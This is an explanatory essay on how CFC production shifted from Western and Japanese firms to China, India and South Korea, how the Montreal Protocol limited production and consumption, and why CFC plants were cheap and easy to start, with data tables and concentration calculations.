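# How CFC production spread to China, India and South Korea, and how the ozone treaty coped

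## CFCs, their makers and the 1987 treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They don't burn and are barely toxic, which made them attractive for jobs where the older chemicals were flammable or poisonous. According to UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development agency, Thomas Midgley, the head of a research team at General Motors, presented them to the American Chemical Society in 1930. Their first purpose was to cool household refrigerators. Manufacturers later put them into air conditioners and aerosol cans, and used them to make the bubbles in plastic foam. Electronics firms cleaned circuit boards with one variety, CFC-113. Halons, related gases that contain bromine, were used mainly to put out fires.

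The uses of CFCs varied widely between countries. In a background paper for a 1986 workshop, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) reported that aerosols accounted for 53% of sales of the two main gases, CFC-11 and CFC-12, inside the European Economic Community (EEC), but only 22% outside it. The United States had banned most aerosol uses in 1978. In Japan, CFC-113 for cleaning made up nearly half of all CFC shipments in 1986, according to figures in *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald 1989), a study for the US Department of Energy. These differences mattered once governments began to discuss cuts, because countries that still used most of their CFCs in aerosols could easily start by switching to cheap, familiar substitutes.

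The stability that made CFCs useful also lets them survive long enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks chlorine atoms off them. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂). The resulting chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂), which releases the chlorine to react again. One chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules this way, and a thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed this mechanism in 1974. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole", which no model had predicted.

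Bromine destroys ozone more efficiently than chlorine does. The usual measure is ozone-depleting potential (ODP), the damage a tonne of a substance does to ozone relative to a tonne of CFC-11. CFC-113 has an ODP of 0.8, while the common halons, which contain bromine, range from 3 to 10.

### The producers

The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982) lists 20 companies that reported their output to the association, an American trade body. One of them, Union Carbide, had stopped production in 1977. The other 19 were based in nine countries.

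| Home country | Companies reporting production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 |
|---|---|
| United States | DuPont, Allied, Pennwalt, Kaiser, Racon |
| Japan | Asahi Glass, Daikin, Mitsui Fluorochemicals, Showa Denko |
| Britain | ICI, ISC Chemicals |
| France | Ugine Kuhlmann, Chloé Chimie |
| West Germany | Hoechst, Kali-Chemie |
| Italy | Montefluos |
| Netherlands | Akzo |
| Canada | Du Pont Canada |
| Australia | Australian Fluorine Chemical |

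There were slightly fewer independent producers than companies on the list. Du Pont Canada was an affiliate of DuPont, and the French CFC businesses became part of Atochem in 1983. Kali-Chemie belonged to Solvay of Belgium, a country that produced no CFCs.

Figures for each company's share are hard to find because the association published only pooled totals, but estimates exist for DuPont. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, a study of the company's regulatory strategy, put its share at more than half of US capacity and nearly a quarter of world capacity in the mid-1970s. The share looked much the same a decade later, when Rachel's Hazardous Waste News' *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone* (1986) gave 20% to 25% of world output.

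DuPont's lead at home was less overwhelming in some products. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the compilation of US federal rules, records the 1986 baselines from which companies later had to cut their supply of CFC-11 to the American market. DuPont's was about 32,100 tonnes, Allied-Signal's 22,700 and Elf Atochem's 21,700. (Elf Atochem's figure reflects takeovers after 1986, when the French group bought Racon and Pennwalt.)

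Industry estimates in Hansard (1987), the record of the British Parliament, put 1986 production of the four main CFCs at 440,000 tonnes in the European Community (about 43% of the total), 300,000 in the United States (29%) and 290,000 in the rest of the world. Japanese shipments that year were about 133,000 tonnes on McDonald's figures, so the European Community, the United States and Japan together made roughly 85% of the total. This share is only a rough guide because it mixes two sources and treats shipments as production.

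The US share of world CFC production fell from over 70% in the early 1960s to 34% in 1984, according to UNEP's paper. The paper attributes the drop to the aerosol ban, but the ban can't explain all of it. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that US manufacturers lost about 20% of the global market because of the ban, which would account for roughly half of the fall.

CFC production in developing countries began before the 1987 treaty. DuPont had subsidiaries or joint ventures in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, and Hoechst had one in Brazil. Allied had a Mexican affiliate and Ugine Kuhlmann a Venezuelan one. Independent local makers were rarer. The association knew of two in India, Navin Fluorine and Agis Chemical Industries, which together made about 1,300 tonnes in 1981, and two in Argentina that had stopped production in 1979.

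Soviet statistics on CFCs ran from 1968 to 1975 and showed growth of 18% a year. The association assumed that this growth had continued and added 15% for the rest of Eastern Europe. This gave about 120,000 tonnes for 1981, or 16% of its world total, an estimate that could easily have been far off. The association entered zero for China, but a UNEP (1982) paper from the same year states that China made both CFC-11 and CFC-12, in quantities that nobody could estimate. "A small group of Western and Japanese companies" is therefore a fair description of the industry as its own records showed it, but those records left out Chinese production and could only guess at the Soviet share.

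### What the treaty controls

In 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, a framework agreement on research and cooperation that set no limits on any chemical. They set limits in the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, which they adopted in September 1987 and which took effect on January 1, 1989.

The treaty's designers chose to control supply because, as McDonald explains, less than 2% of CFCs and halons escaped during manufacture. The rest leaked from cans, foams and machines, which had too many users for any government to monitor. Factories and ports were much easier to watch. An Australian assessment, *Chlorofluorocarbons and Halons that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1989), notes that the treaty did not require countries to control how the chemicals were used. Governments could ban particular uses or let scarcity raise the price.

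The treaty limits two quantities for each country, production and consumption. "Consumption" has a special meaning here:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Quantities are measured in ODP tonnes, which are tonnes of each substance multiplied by its ODP. Suppose a country makes 10,000 tonnes of CFC-11 (ODP 1.0) and 5,000 tonnes of CFC-113 (ODP 0.8), imports 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 (ODP 1.0) and exports 4,000 tonnes of CFC-11. Its production is 10,000 + (5,000 × 0.8) = 14,000 ODP tonnes. Its consumption is 14,000 + 1,000 − 4,000 = 11,000 ODP tonnes. The limits apply to the group's total, so the country may cut whichever CFC it finds easiest to give up.

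The treaty limits both production and consumption, and each limit covers a gap in the other. If only consumption were capped, a producing country could comply by exporting its surplus. A cap on production alone would place no obligation on countries without factories, which could buy as much as foreign plants would sell them. In 1986, EEC producers exported about 111,000 of the 372,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 they made.

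The amended text, as given by UNEP, defines production as the amount produced, minus the amount destroyed by approved technologies and the amount "entirely used as feedstock" for other chemicals. Recycled material does not count as production. The feedstock rule matters in practice because carbon tetrachloride, itself an ozone-depleting substance, is the main raw material for CFC-11 and CFC-12.

The treaty's original cuts were modest. Industrialized countries had to freeze CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels from July 1989, then cut both to 80% of those levels from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. For halons, the treaty required only a freeze, from 1992. Producers could exceed the production limits by 10% of the 1986 level, or 15% from July 1998, partly to supply the "basic domestic needs" of developing countries.

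Article 5 of the treaty allowed developing countries with low consumption per person to delay compliance with each step by ten years. These countries are usually called Article 5 countries, and the delay is usually called the grace period.

The United States applied the limits through company quotas. A US Environmental Protection Agency rule (EPA, 1992) gave each company that had produced or imported the chemicals in the baseline year an allowance that shrank on a fixed schedule. Companies could trade allowances, and could produce more than their allowance to supply Article 5 countries. Such a system is simple to run when there are few producers.

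The treaty also let its parties tighten the limits on substances it already covered. This took a two-thirds vote, provided the majority represented at least half of the parties' consumption, and the decision bound even the parties that had voted against it. Adding new substances took a formal amendment, which each country had to ratify. The parties made the changes that matter most for CFCs at four meetings.

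| Meeting | Main changes |
|---|---|
| London, 1990 | CFC phase-out in industrialized countries by 2000; controls on carbon tetrachloride; creation of the Multilateral Fund |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | CFC phase-out in industrialized countries brought forward to January 1, 1996; controls on HCFCs, the weaker ozone-depleting gases that were replacing CFCs |
| Montreal, 1997 | Licenses for imports and exports |
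| Beijing, 1999 | Limits on HCFC production; a timetable for ending the CFC output that industrialized countries still made for basic domestic needs |

Article 5 countries kept their CFC deadline of 2010. The industrialized countries' deadline, set at 2000 in London, had moved forward to 1996 in Copenhagen, so the gap grew from ten years to fourteen. Article 5 countries' first obligation was to freeze their CFCs in July 1999 at the average level of 1995 to 1997. For the three and a half years before that, established producers had to keep their plants shut, apart from narrow exemptions, while plants in Article 5 countries faced neither a cut nor a freeze. After the freeze, Article 5 countries had to halve their CFCs by 2005 and cut them by 85% by 2007.

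### Few producers as an explanation

Many accounts credit the treaty's success partly to how few companies made CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe describe a concentrated and politically powerful industry, with "fewer than half a dozen major producers", that stood to gain from regulation because it could sell more expensive substitutes. The costs were spread so thinly among users that resistance stayed weak. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, likewise contrasts a small group of large producers with user industries too varied to coordinate.

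The economist Mancur Olson set out the theory behind this in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), quoted in a Princeton lecture on international cooperation (Hannam 2013). He argued that people in large groups will not act for their common interest unless something compels or specially rewards them. Small groups manage it more easily. Climate change is the usual contrast to ozone depletion, and Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, stresses that a much broader set of activities causes climate change.

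The claim combines several effects that need not occur together. A government can negotiate with six companies, and police them, more easily than six hundred. Large companies with research budgets can also turn a ban into a new business, but that depends at least as much on their size and skill as on their number.

The CFC industry was just as concentrated between 1977 and 1985 as in 1987, yet talks on international controls in those earlier years made no progress. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, describes a British government heavily influenced by ICI and a European Community that resisted controls throughout. A small number of producers can block a treaty about as easily as they can support one. In the mid-1980s the science, the prospects for substitutes and DuPont's position changed, while the number of producers stayed roughly the same. The small number of producers can therefore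 at most have helped once other conditions were in place.

Drawing on the standard histories by Richard Benedick and Edward Parson, Sunstein argues that the United States backed the treaty because its expected benefits at home, above all fewer deaths from skin cancer, far exceeded the costs. He argues that the country would have gained even by acting alone. This is a persuasive explanation of American support, but it explains less well why a poorer country with a growing CFC industry would agree to close it. Barrett (2008) starts from that kind of problem in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, arguing that a treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance, for instance through trade restrictions.

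The spread of production is a useful test of these explanations, and it casts some doubt on them. By the late 1990s most legal CFC output came from developing countries, above all from dozens of small plants in China. These plants had no patented substitutes to profit from. Maxwell and Briscoe themselves name small producers, especially in developing countries, as the main losers from the new rules. If the treaty worked because it suited a few large companies, it should have run into serious trouble at this point. If the phase-out went ahead anyway, there must be another reason it succeeded.

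One weakness of this test is that "few" depends on what one counts. China had dozens of plants but one government, and governments sign treaties. Production could spread across many more companies and plants while the number of countries negotiating hardly changed. Having few producers may also have helped to get the treaty written but mattered much less once money and trade rules were in place. Evidence from the 1990s bears mainly on whether the treaty could survive new producers. It can't show whether governments would have agreed in 1987 if there had been fifty companies instead of twenty.

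## How far production shifted, 1986–2010

Article 5 countries made about 5% of the world's CFCs in 1986 and about 69% in 1997, according to the production figures that governments in the Montreal Protocol send to the Ozone Secretariat, the UNEP office that administers the treaty. These shares reveal little about the number of producers, since the increase could have come from a single large plant or from many small firms in different countries.

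### Firms, plants and countries

Producer concentration is the degree to which output comes from a few firms, countries or plants. Firms decide whether to fight a treaty or invest in substitutes, but only governments can sign one. Inspectors have to visit the plants, even if only a few firms own them.

Economists mostly use two measures. The simpler one is the combined share of the largest few producers, often the top four. It ignores how those four divide their share, and it ignores everyone below them. The Herfindahl index takes in every producer, by squaring each one's percentage share and adding up the squares:

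H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with many tiny producers scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized producers that would have the same score, so an index of 2,500 corresponds to four such producers.

Firm and country concentration can move in opposite directions. Suppose that countries A, B, C and D each have one firm, and that each firm makes 25% of world output. The index is then 4 × 25² = 2,500 for both firms and countries. Some years later, C has stopped production, A and B make 20% each, and D has twenty small firms that make 3% each, or 60% together. The index for firms has fallen to 20² + 20² + (20 × 3²) = 980, while the index for countries has risen to 20² + 20² + 60² = 4,400.

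| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the four largest firms | 100% | 46% |
| Herfindahl index, firms | 2,500 | 980 |
| Share of the largest country | 25% | 60% |
| Herfindahl index, countries | 2,500 | 4,400 |

The industry went from four equal firms to the equivalent of ten, but from four equal producing countries to the equivalent of little more than two. The index for firms also depends on who owns the plants. If a single state company owned all twenty plants in D, that index would be 4,400, and the figure of 980 would apply only to plants.

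### Production from 1986 to 2010

The table gives CFC production in ODP tonnes, rounded to the nearest hundred except for 2010. A dash means there is no complete figure.

| Year | Industrialized countries | Article 5 countries | World | Article 5 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 1,016,200 | 56,100 | 1,072,300 | 5% |
| 1990 | – | – | – | – |
| 1994 | 184,000 | – | – | – |
| 1996 | 50,600 | 109,100 | 159,700 | 68% |
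| 1997 | 49,100 | 110,100 | 159,200 | 69% |
| 1998 | 46,100 | 100,800 | 146,900 | 69% |
| 1999 | 49,800 | 97,400 | 147,200 | 66% |
| 2000 | 52,400 | 73,300 | 125,700 | 58% |
| 2005 | – | at most 54,300 (legal limit) | – | – |
| 2010 | 0 (CFC-11 only) | 359 (CFC-11 only) | 359 (CFC-11 only) | – |

The rows for 1986 and 1997 are based on the country reports that UNEP compiled for the parties' 1999 meeting. The 1996 row comes from UNEP's *Report of the Secretariat on Information Provided by the Parties* (1998), and the 1998 and 1999 rows come from the 2001 report of the same title. The figures for 2000 come from UNEP's *Information Provided by the Parties in Accordance with Article 7* (2002).

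Any world production total for 1990 would have to include estimates, because the treaty requires annual figures only from the year it takes effect for a country, and China ratified in 1991. The consumption data for 1990 were also incomplete, omitting both China and India, according to India Environment Portal's *Drop in consumption level of CFCs, halons*.

The 1994 and 2010 figures come from the UNEP Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Decision XXX/3 TEAP Task Force Report on Unexpected Emissions of Trichlorofluoromethane (CFC-11)* (2019), written by technical experts who advise the treaty's parties. The 1994 figure of 184,000 tonnes appears in a passage about industrialized countries, which by then had to be 75% below their 1986 level and were about 82% below it.

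The entry for 2005 is a ceiling, so actual output may well have been lower. It is half of the Article 5 countries' 1995–97 average of 108,548 tonnes and excludes a small extra allowance for supplying one another. In 2010 Article 5 countries could make CFC-11 only for essential uses such as medical inhalers. Reported world output of CFC-11 was 359 tonnes that year and has been zero since 2015. A later section covers unreported production.

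Several of the published totals need care, starting with the panel's own summary of 1986. The panel put world production at 1.07 million tonnes and attributed 908,000 of them, "90%", to the 24 members of the OECD, a group of rich market economies. Only 11 of those members made any CFCs, and 908,000 is 85% of 1.07 million. In the country returns, 13 industrialized countries made 1,016,228 tonnes in 1986, or 908,954 without Russia (105,296) and the Czech Republic (1,978). That smaller figure is 89% of industrialized output, so the panel, or whoever first did the sum, probably divided by industrialized output instead of world output. The panel also gave its figures in tonnes, but they match ODP tonnes.

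Russia's production causes similar confusion in the 1996 figures. The panel said industrialized countries were limited that year to 34,000 tonnes, for essential uses and for supply to Article 5 countries. According to UNEP, they made 50,613 tonnes, of which Russia made 16,770. The remainder is 33,843 tonnes, so the panel's figure almost certainly excludes Russia. Treating it as the total for all industrialized countries would put the Article 5 share at 76% instead of 68%.

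UNEP's summary figures can also mislead. The summary table for 1997 omits Greece, which made 14,045 tonnes in 1986 and 1,530 in 1997 (the table above adds them back). UNEP's charts give Article 5 production in 1986 as 44,338 tonnes because they cover only the seven countries that reported for every year on the chart. The reports for 1999 and 2000 compare world output with a "base" of 1,124,776 tonnes, which is the industrialized countries' 1986 production plus the Article 5 countries' average for 1995 to 1997.

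The Article 5 share dropped in 2000 partly because Russia produced more. Russian plants were about to close, and the government told UNEP that it was stockpiling CFCs in advance. Russian output rose from 18,417 tonnes in 1999 to about 25,000 in 2000, and production ended on December 20 of that year. If Russia is excluded from every year's total, the Article 5 share fell only from about 76% in 1997 to about 73% in 2000.

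These accounting details don't change the broad picture, but the data countries reported are rough. For 1999, total reported CFC exports were 30% higher than total reported imports. UNEP's list of producers of CFCs and other ozone-depleting substances for 2001 puts South Korea in both groups. It seems safest to rely on these figures only for large differences.

### Collapse and growth

The change from 5% to 69% came mostly from rich countries cutting production, rather than from production moving to poorer ones. Between 1986 and 1997, industrialized countries cut their output by about 967,000 tonnes, while Article 5 countries raised theirs by about 54,000 tonnes, less than 6% of the amount cut.

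Two hypothetical cases help to separate the causes. Suppose first that Article 5 countries had expanded exactly as they did, while industrialized countries carried on at their 1986 level. The Article 5 share would have been:

110,080 ÷ (110,080 + 1,016,228) = 9.8%

Now suppose that industrialized output had collapsed as it did, while Article 5 countries stayed at their 1986 level:

56,068 ÷ (56,068 + 49,071) = 53.3%

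Growth in developing countries alone would have raised the share by about 5 percentage points, and the collapse elsewhere alone would have raised it by about 48. The actual rise was 64 points. The remaining 11 points come from the two together, because an extra tonne adds more to the share when total production is smaller. Splitting those 11 points equally attributes about 10 of the 64 points to growth and about 54 to the collapse.

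In *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, Zhao and Ortolano put China's share of the world's production of all ozone-depleting substances at 34% in 1997. They give the same two explanations for the rise in China's share, without saying which mattered more: industrialized countries phased out halons and CFCs, and Chinese demand grew quickly in a booming economy, especially for refrigerators, foams and fire protection.

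For Article 5 countries as a group, though, rising demand was a minor part of the story. Their CFC consumption went up by only 7% between 1986 and 1997, from about 131,000 to 139,900 tonnes, while their production nearly doubled. The gap between consumption and production is what they imported on balance:

| ODP tonnes | 1986 | 1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 131,000 | 139,900 | +8,900 |
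| Production | 56,100 | 110,100 | +54,000 |
| Net imports | 75,000 | 29,800 | −45,100 |

More than four-fifths of the new production therefore replaced imports. In China, for example, Zhao and Ortolano report that imports fell from 40% of CFC consumption in 1991 to 5% in 1997. Because new production was replacing imports, the two causes in the calculation above weren't independent. Some of the growth in developing countries may have happened only because foreign suppliers were closing down, and the calculation doesn't measure how much.

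The growth was also entirely Asian, at least among countries with complete records. UNEP's regional totals show that output from the three Asian Article 5 producing countries (the Asian total minus Japan) rose from about 15,100 tonnes in 1986 to 80,900 in 1998. Over the same period, output from the four Latin American producing countries fell from 29,200 tonnes to 19,800. DuPont and other established companies had most of their subsidiaries in Latin America, so they lost ground in the developing world too, or at least did not expand there.

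By 1997 industrialized countries produced few CFCs. The United States made 739 tonnes, down from 311,000 in 1986, and France and Germany made none. The largest industrialized producer was now, unexpectedly, the Netherlands, with 14,844 tonnes, just ahead of Russia. Dutch output had fallen by only 65% since 1986.

Article 5 countries still depended on such plants. In 1999 they accounted for 90% of the world's CFC imports but only 43% of its exports. Some of the remaining output fell outside the treaty's exemptions. UNEP could match only 68% of Dutch production that year to supplies for Article 5 countries, and it recorded smaller discrepancies for Britain and Italy.

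### The companies' own series

Many older accounts of the CFC industry use a different set of numbers, from the companies themselves. The Chemical Manufacturers Association ran the early surveys, including the 1981 survey that listed China at zero. In 1989 the producers set up a successor, the Alternative Fluorocarbons Environmental Acceptability Study (AFEAS). Companies reported their production and sales to an outside auditor, and the series continued until 2003.

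AFEAS data had two advantages over government returns. They went back to the 1930s, when manufacture began, and they divided sales by use, which UNEP has never done. Anyone who models emissions needs to know how much was sold for each use, because a CFC in an aerosol can reaches the air almost at once, while one in insulating foam may take decades.

Reporting to AFEAS was voluntary, and the UNEP Technology and Economic Assessment Panel lists China, India, Russia, the Czech Republic, Romania and both Koreas as missing from its data. The panel estimates that AFEAS covered about 90% of world production in 1990 and 50% in 1993, and that coverage fell further as production shifted to Article 5 countries.

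UNEP's country returns allow a rough check on those percentages. In 1986 Russia, the Czech Republic and the three Asian producers with complete records made about 122,000 tonnes, or 11% of the world total, which agrees well with the survey's coverage of about 90% a few years later. By 1997 the industrialized countries in the survey made about 34,000 tonnes. Adding perhaps 20,000 tonnes from Latin America brings the total to about a third of world output.

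The 50% coverage figure for 1993 may be too low, as it is harder to reconcile with the other data. In 1994, industrialized countries still made 184,000 tonnes, and Article 5 countries probably made close to the 108,000 tonnes they averaged from 1995. Coverage could be as low as half only if Russia made more than 50,000 of the 184,000 tonnes, which is possible, since it had made twice that much in 1986.

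A survey that covers a shrinking share of production exaggerates a decline. If world output fell from 100 to 50 while coverage fell from 90% to 50%, the survey total would fall from 90 to 25, a drop of 72% rather than 50%. Taken alone, the AFEAS figures would make the decline in CFC production look much faster than it was, because they left out the new producers.

Filling the gaps took a lot of guesswork, most of all for Russia. In a first draft of its 2019 report, the panel assumed that CFC-11 production rose in a straight line from zero in 1967 to 32,658 tonnes in 1980. It based the 1980 figure on the assumption that CFC-11 made up 41% of Soviet capacity, its average share of Russian output between 1986 and 1992. It then added an amount for two plants built in 1980 and 1983, which were reportedly running at a quarter of their capacity in 1984. One of them was at Yavan, in Tajikistan, so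 "Russia" in the early figures means the Soviet Union. Russia later sent its own estimates, but these too relied on plant capacities and operating records, because nobody had required production reports at the time.

The American association's guess of 120,000 tonnes for the Soviet bloc in 1981 looks too high. Total Soviet capacity in the early 1980s, including CFC-113, was only about 80,000 tonnes.

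### Many plants, few governments

In 1986, before production shifted, the United States made 29% of the world's CFCs, Germany 12%, Japan 11%, and Russia and Britain about 10% each, according to the country returns. The Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration, was about 1,400 for all countries, roughly what it would be if seven countries had produced equal amounts.

The European Community complicates this, because its members took part in the treaty as a bloc and reported their consumption as one. Its seven producing members together made 41%. If the Community counts as a single government, the index doubles to about 2,800, or between three and four equal producers. On that count the Community, the United States, Japan and Russia had 91% of world output among them. (The Community, the United States and Japan alone had 82%, a little less than the 85% that the industry's estimates suggested.)

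If China's share of CFC production in 1997 was close to its 34% share for all ozone-depleting substances, China alone contributes 34² = 1,156 to the index. Seven other Article 5 producers (India, Mexico, Romania, South Africa, Venezuela and the two Koreas) then had about 27% of the world total among them. The index for all countries was somewhere between 1,500 and 2,150, depending on how those seven divided their share. Counting the European Community as one government raises the range to between about 1,800 and 2,500.

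| Herfindahl index by country | 1986 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Each European country counted separately | 1,400 | 1,500–2,150 |
| European Community counted as one | 2,800 | 1,800–2,500 |

Whether production became more or less concentrated by country depends on how one counts Europe, but the change was moderate either way. In both years, production was about as concentrated as if four to seven countries had shared it equally, though the producing countries were mostly different.

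Nobody has published the company shares needed to calculate a world concentration index by firm, but there is little doubt that the index fell. DuPont alone, with 20% to 25% of world output in the mid-1980s, contributed between 400 and 625 to it. If thirty Chinese firms had split China's 34% share equally in 1997, they would have contributed a total of 39. The real plants varied in size, but no plausible division of China's output among dozens of plants would bring the index back to its old level.

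Output shares also leave out idle plants. In June 1999 Klaus Töpfer, the head of UNEP, warned that the world's capacity to make ozone-depleting substances already far exceeded demand, according to UNEP's *Report of the Nineteenth Meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group* (1999). Excess capacity makes a phase-out harder to police, since an idle plant can restart when prices rise.

If anything, the number of countries producing CFCs fell slightly. Thirteen industrialized countries made CFCs in 1986 and nine in 1997, and UNEP counted ten Article 5 countries as producers. By 2004, only eight Article 5 countries made any ozone-depleting substance, according to UNEP's *Information Provided by the Parties in Accordance with Article 7* (2005).

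The Multilateral Fund, which paid developing countries to end production on agreed schedules, reached agreements with seven governments: Argentina, China, India, Mexico, North Korea, Romania and Venezuela. That was a manageable number for diplomats, but closing the plants was harder. A Western government in 1987 could call its CFC producers to one meeting, whereas the Chinese government had to find and close dozens of plants to keep its promise.

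## Why CFCs were easy to start making

Chemical companies faced few obstacles to starting CFC production in the 1980s, which largely explains why China later had dozens of plants to close. Economists use the term "barrier to entry" for anything that makes it harder or costlier for a newcomer to start producing than for an established firm to continue. A newcomer can overcome many barriers alone, by raising money, building a plant or training operators, but a rival that owns a patent or trade secret can refuse to sell it. Companies didn't need a rival's consent to make CFC-11 or CFC-12, but to make HFC-134a, the main replacement for CFC-12 in refrigerators and car air conditioners, they had to get consent or develop their own process.

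The barriers to making CFCs were lower for companies that already made a related gas, especially the refrigerant HCFC-22. The ratings in this table are rough judgments for the 1980s and 1990s.

| Barrier | Company already making HCFC-22 | Newcomer to fluorine chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Very low | Low |
| Patents | None | None |
| Raw materials | Low | Moderate to high, depending on the country |
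| Equipment | Very low | Low to moderate |
| Capital | Low | Moderate to high |
| Minimum efficient size | Low | Low |
| Skilled labour | Low | Moderate |
| Access to customers | Low at home, higher abroad | Low at home, higher abroad |

### Two raw materials and a catalyst

CFC-11 and CFC-12 come out of the same reactor. Producers feed it with carbon tetrachloride, whose molecule is a carbon atom with four chlorine atoms attached, and hydrogen fluoride. With the help of an antimony catalyst, fluorine replaces the chlorine one atom at a time:

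CCl₄ + HF → CCl₃F + HCl (CFC-11)

CCl₃F + HF → CCl₂F₂ + HCl (CFC-12)

A distillation column then separates the products and returns whatever has not fully reacted. Operators can adjust the proportions of CFC-11 and CFC-12, and according to the UNEP Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, either could comfortably make up 30% to 70% of a traditional plant's output. A producer could therefore respond to demand from foam makers, who mostly wanted CFC-11, or refrigerator makers, who mostly wanted CFC-12.

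The weights of the molecules show how much raw material a tonne of CFC-11 requires. In relative units, carbon tetrachloride weighs 153.8, hydrogen fluoride 20.0, CFC-11 137.4 and hydrogen chloride 36.5. One molecule of each raw material yields one molecule of each product, so a perfect plant would have this balance:

| Tonnes in | | Tonnes out | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tetrachloride (153.8 ÷ 137.4) | 1.12 | CFC-11 | 1.00 |
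| Hydrogen fluoride (20.0 ÷ 137.4) | 0.15 | Hydrogen chloride (36.5 ÷ 137.4) | 0.27 |
| Total | 1.27 | Total | 1.27 |

The panel puts actual use per tonne of CFC-11 at 1.14 to 1.25 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride and 0.16 to 0.18 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride. The theoretical minimum for carbon tetrachloride is 1.12 tonnes, so plants turned between about 90% and 98% of it into CFC-11. The least efficient plant in that range bought only about 10% more carbon tetrachloride per tonne of CFC-11 than the most efficient, so inexperience raised a plant's costs but not enough to ruin it.

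### Old knowledge and expired patents

Ferguson, Muir and Young (1990) wrote in *Technology Trends in CFC and Halons Replacement* that CFCs "can be produced with simple chemical reactions", and manufacturers could make them cheaply in bulk and at high purity. Companies had been doing so since the 1930s, so the original patents had run out decades before the ozone treaty. The know-how was public too. When the panel described the process in 2019, it could rely on a survey of the industry published in 1963. The panel also found that no single way of running a plant was best, since many different settings gave much the same result. Newcomers therefore didn't have to discover secret settings known only to established producers.

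South Korea developed its own process for making CFCs. It began producing CFC-12 in 1977 with technology from the Korea Institute of Science and Technology, a government research institute, according to a case study in Jha and Hoffmann's *Achieving Objectives of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, a collection from the late 1990s. The institute and a private company later developed the technology for CFC-11. South Korean plants made about 8,800 tonnes of the two gases in 1994, by which time imports of both had nearly stopped.

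Indian companies bought the technology instead. Jayashree Watal, who wrote one of the Indian studies in Jha and Hoffmann, reports that producers paid $1.5 million for it in the late 1980s. This can't apply to every Indian producer, because Navin Fluorine was already making CFCs in 1981. India developed its own processes for the two main halons in the 1990s, so companies probably bought the CFC technology to save time.

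### Plants that could change product in a week

The equipment for CFC-11 and CFC-12 was ordinary for the chemical industry, so a newcomer could buy everything it needed, but it could still run the plant badly. Mild steel, the cheap grade that builders use, is normally good enough for the reactor. However, a change in how the plant runs can, somewhat unpredictably, make the mixture corrosive enough to corrode through thick metal within hours, which the panel notes makes operators wary of drastic changes. Hydrogen fluoride is also dangerous to handle, and the pumps for it are expensive and difficult to maintain.

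The Soviet Union's experience is the best evidence that competence mattered. It had made CFCs since the 1960s, but the two plants it built in the early 1980s had operating problems and ran far below capacity. The sources don't record whether corrosion was the cause, so this shows only that even an experienced producer could have trouble running such a plant.

A company that already made HCFC-22 had most of what it needed to make CFCs. HCFC-22 is made in similar equipment by a very similar reaction, which uses chloroform instead of carbon tetrachloride. Some companies ran "swing plants" that alternated between HCFC-22 and the two CFCs. To switch, operators emptied the plant of chemicals, including the catalyst, and restarted it with the other raw material. This took about a week. They typically switched once or twice a year, when the plant had to stop for maintenance anyway, and the staff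 needed hardly any extra training.

Switching a plant from HCFC-22 to CFCs made it somewhat less efficient, because each gas needs different heating, cooling and distillation. The panel estimated that an adapted plant could make only 50% to 75% as much CFC-11 as HCFC-22, though it might also make a similar quantity of CFC-12. Even so, any HCFC-22 producer could potentially make CFCs. This later complicated the phase-out, because a company that stopped making CFCs could start again just as easily, and agreements to close CFC production had to guard against that.

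Nobody seems to have published the cost of a typical CFC plant of the period, but the panel ranked the options by cost when it considered who might have been making CFC-11 illegally after 2010. It judged that a company would need to invest little to use an existing HCFC-22 plant, but a lot to build a conventional plant from new parts. It also expected a company building a new plant to have trouble finding and training staff. The process had not changed since the 1980s, so the ranking should hold for that period too.

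A plant could also be small. When the minimum efficient size (the lowest output at which a plant's cost per tonne comes close to the best in the industry) is large, each entrant has to win a big share of the market at once. World capacity for CFC-11 and CFC-12 was about 1.24 million tonnes in 1990, according to UNEP's *The Economic Implications for Developing Countries of the Montreal Protocol* (1990). A plant of 10,000 tonnes, the top of the range that the panel expected for a new small producer, would have been 0.8% of that capacity. South Korea's output of CFC-12 in 1986 was 1,405 tonnes, equal to about 0.1% of 1990 world capacity.

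Survival at that size doesn't prove that a plant was efficient. South Korea had a long-standing policy of replacing imports with local products, and a protected plant can last for years with costs that would put it out of business elsewhere. But a company selling at home behind such protection had little need to match DuPont's costs.

Local producers could easily win customers at home, because CFC-12 from one maker works as well in a refrigerator as CFC-12 from another. Developing countries imported far more CFCs than they exported in 1986, so their producers had an existing market to take over. Exporting was harder. Shipra Das, in another of the Indian studies in Jha and Hoffmann, found that India's new CFC industry had aimed about 70% of its production at foreign buyers. Its producers had counted on sales to industrialized countries, which were giving up CFCs, and they complained that Western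 companies were still allowed to supply developing countries. The industry was so easy to enter that too many companies did, and by the mid-1990s India's producers reported using no more than half of their capacity.

### The substitutes

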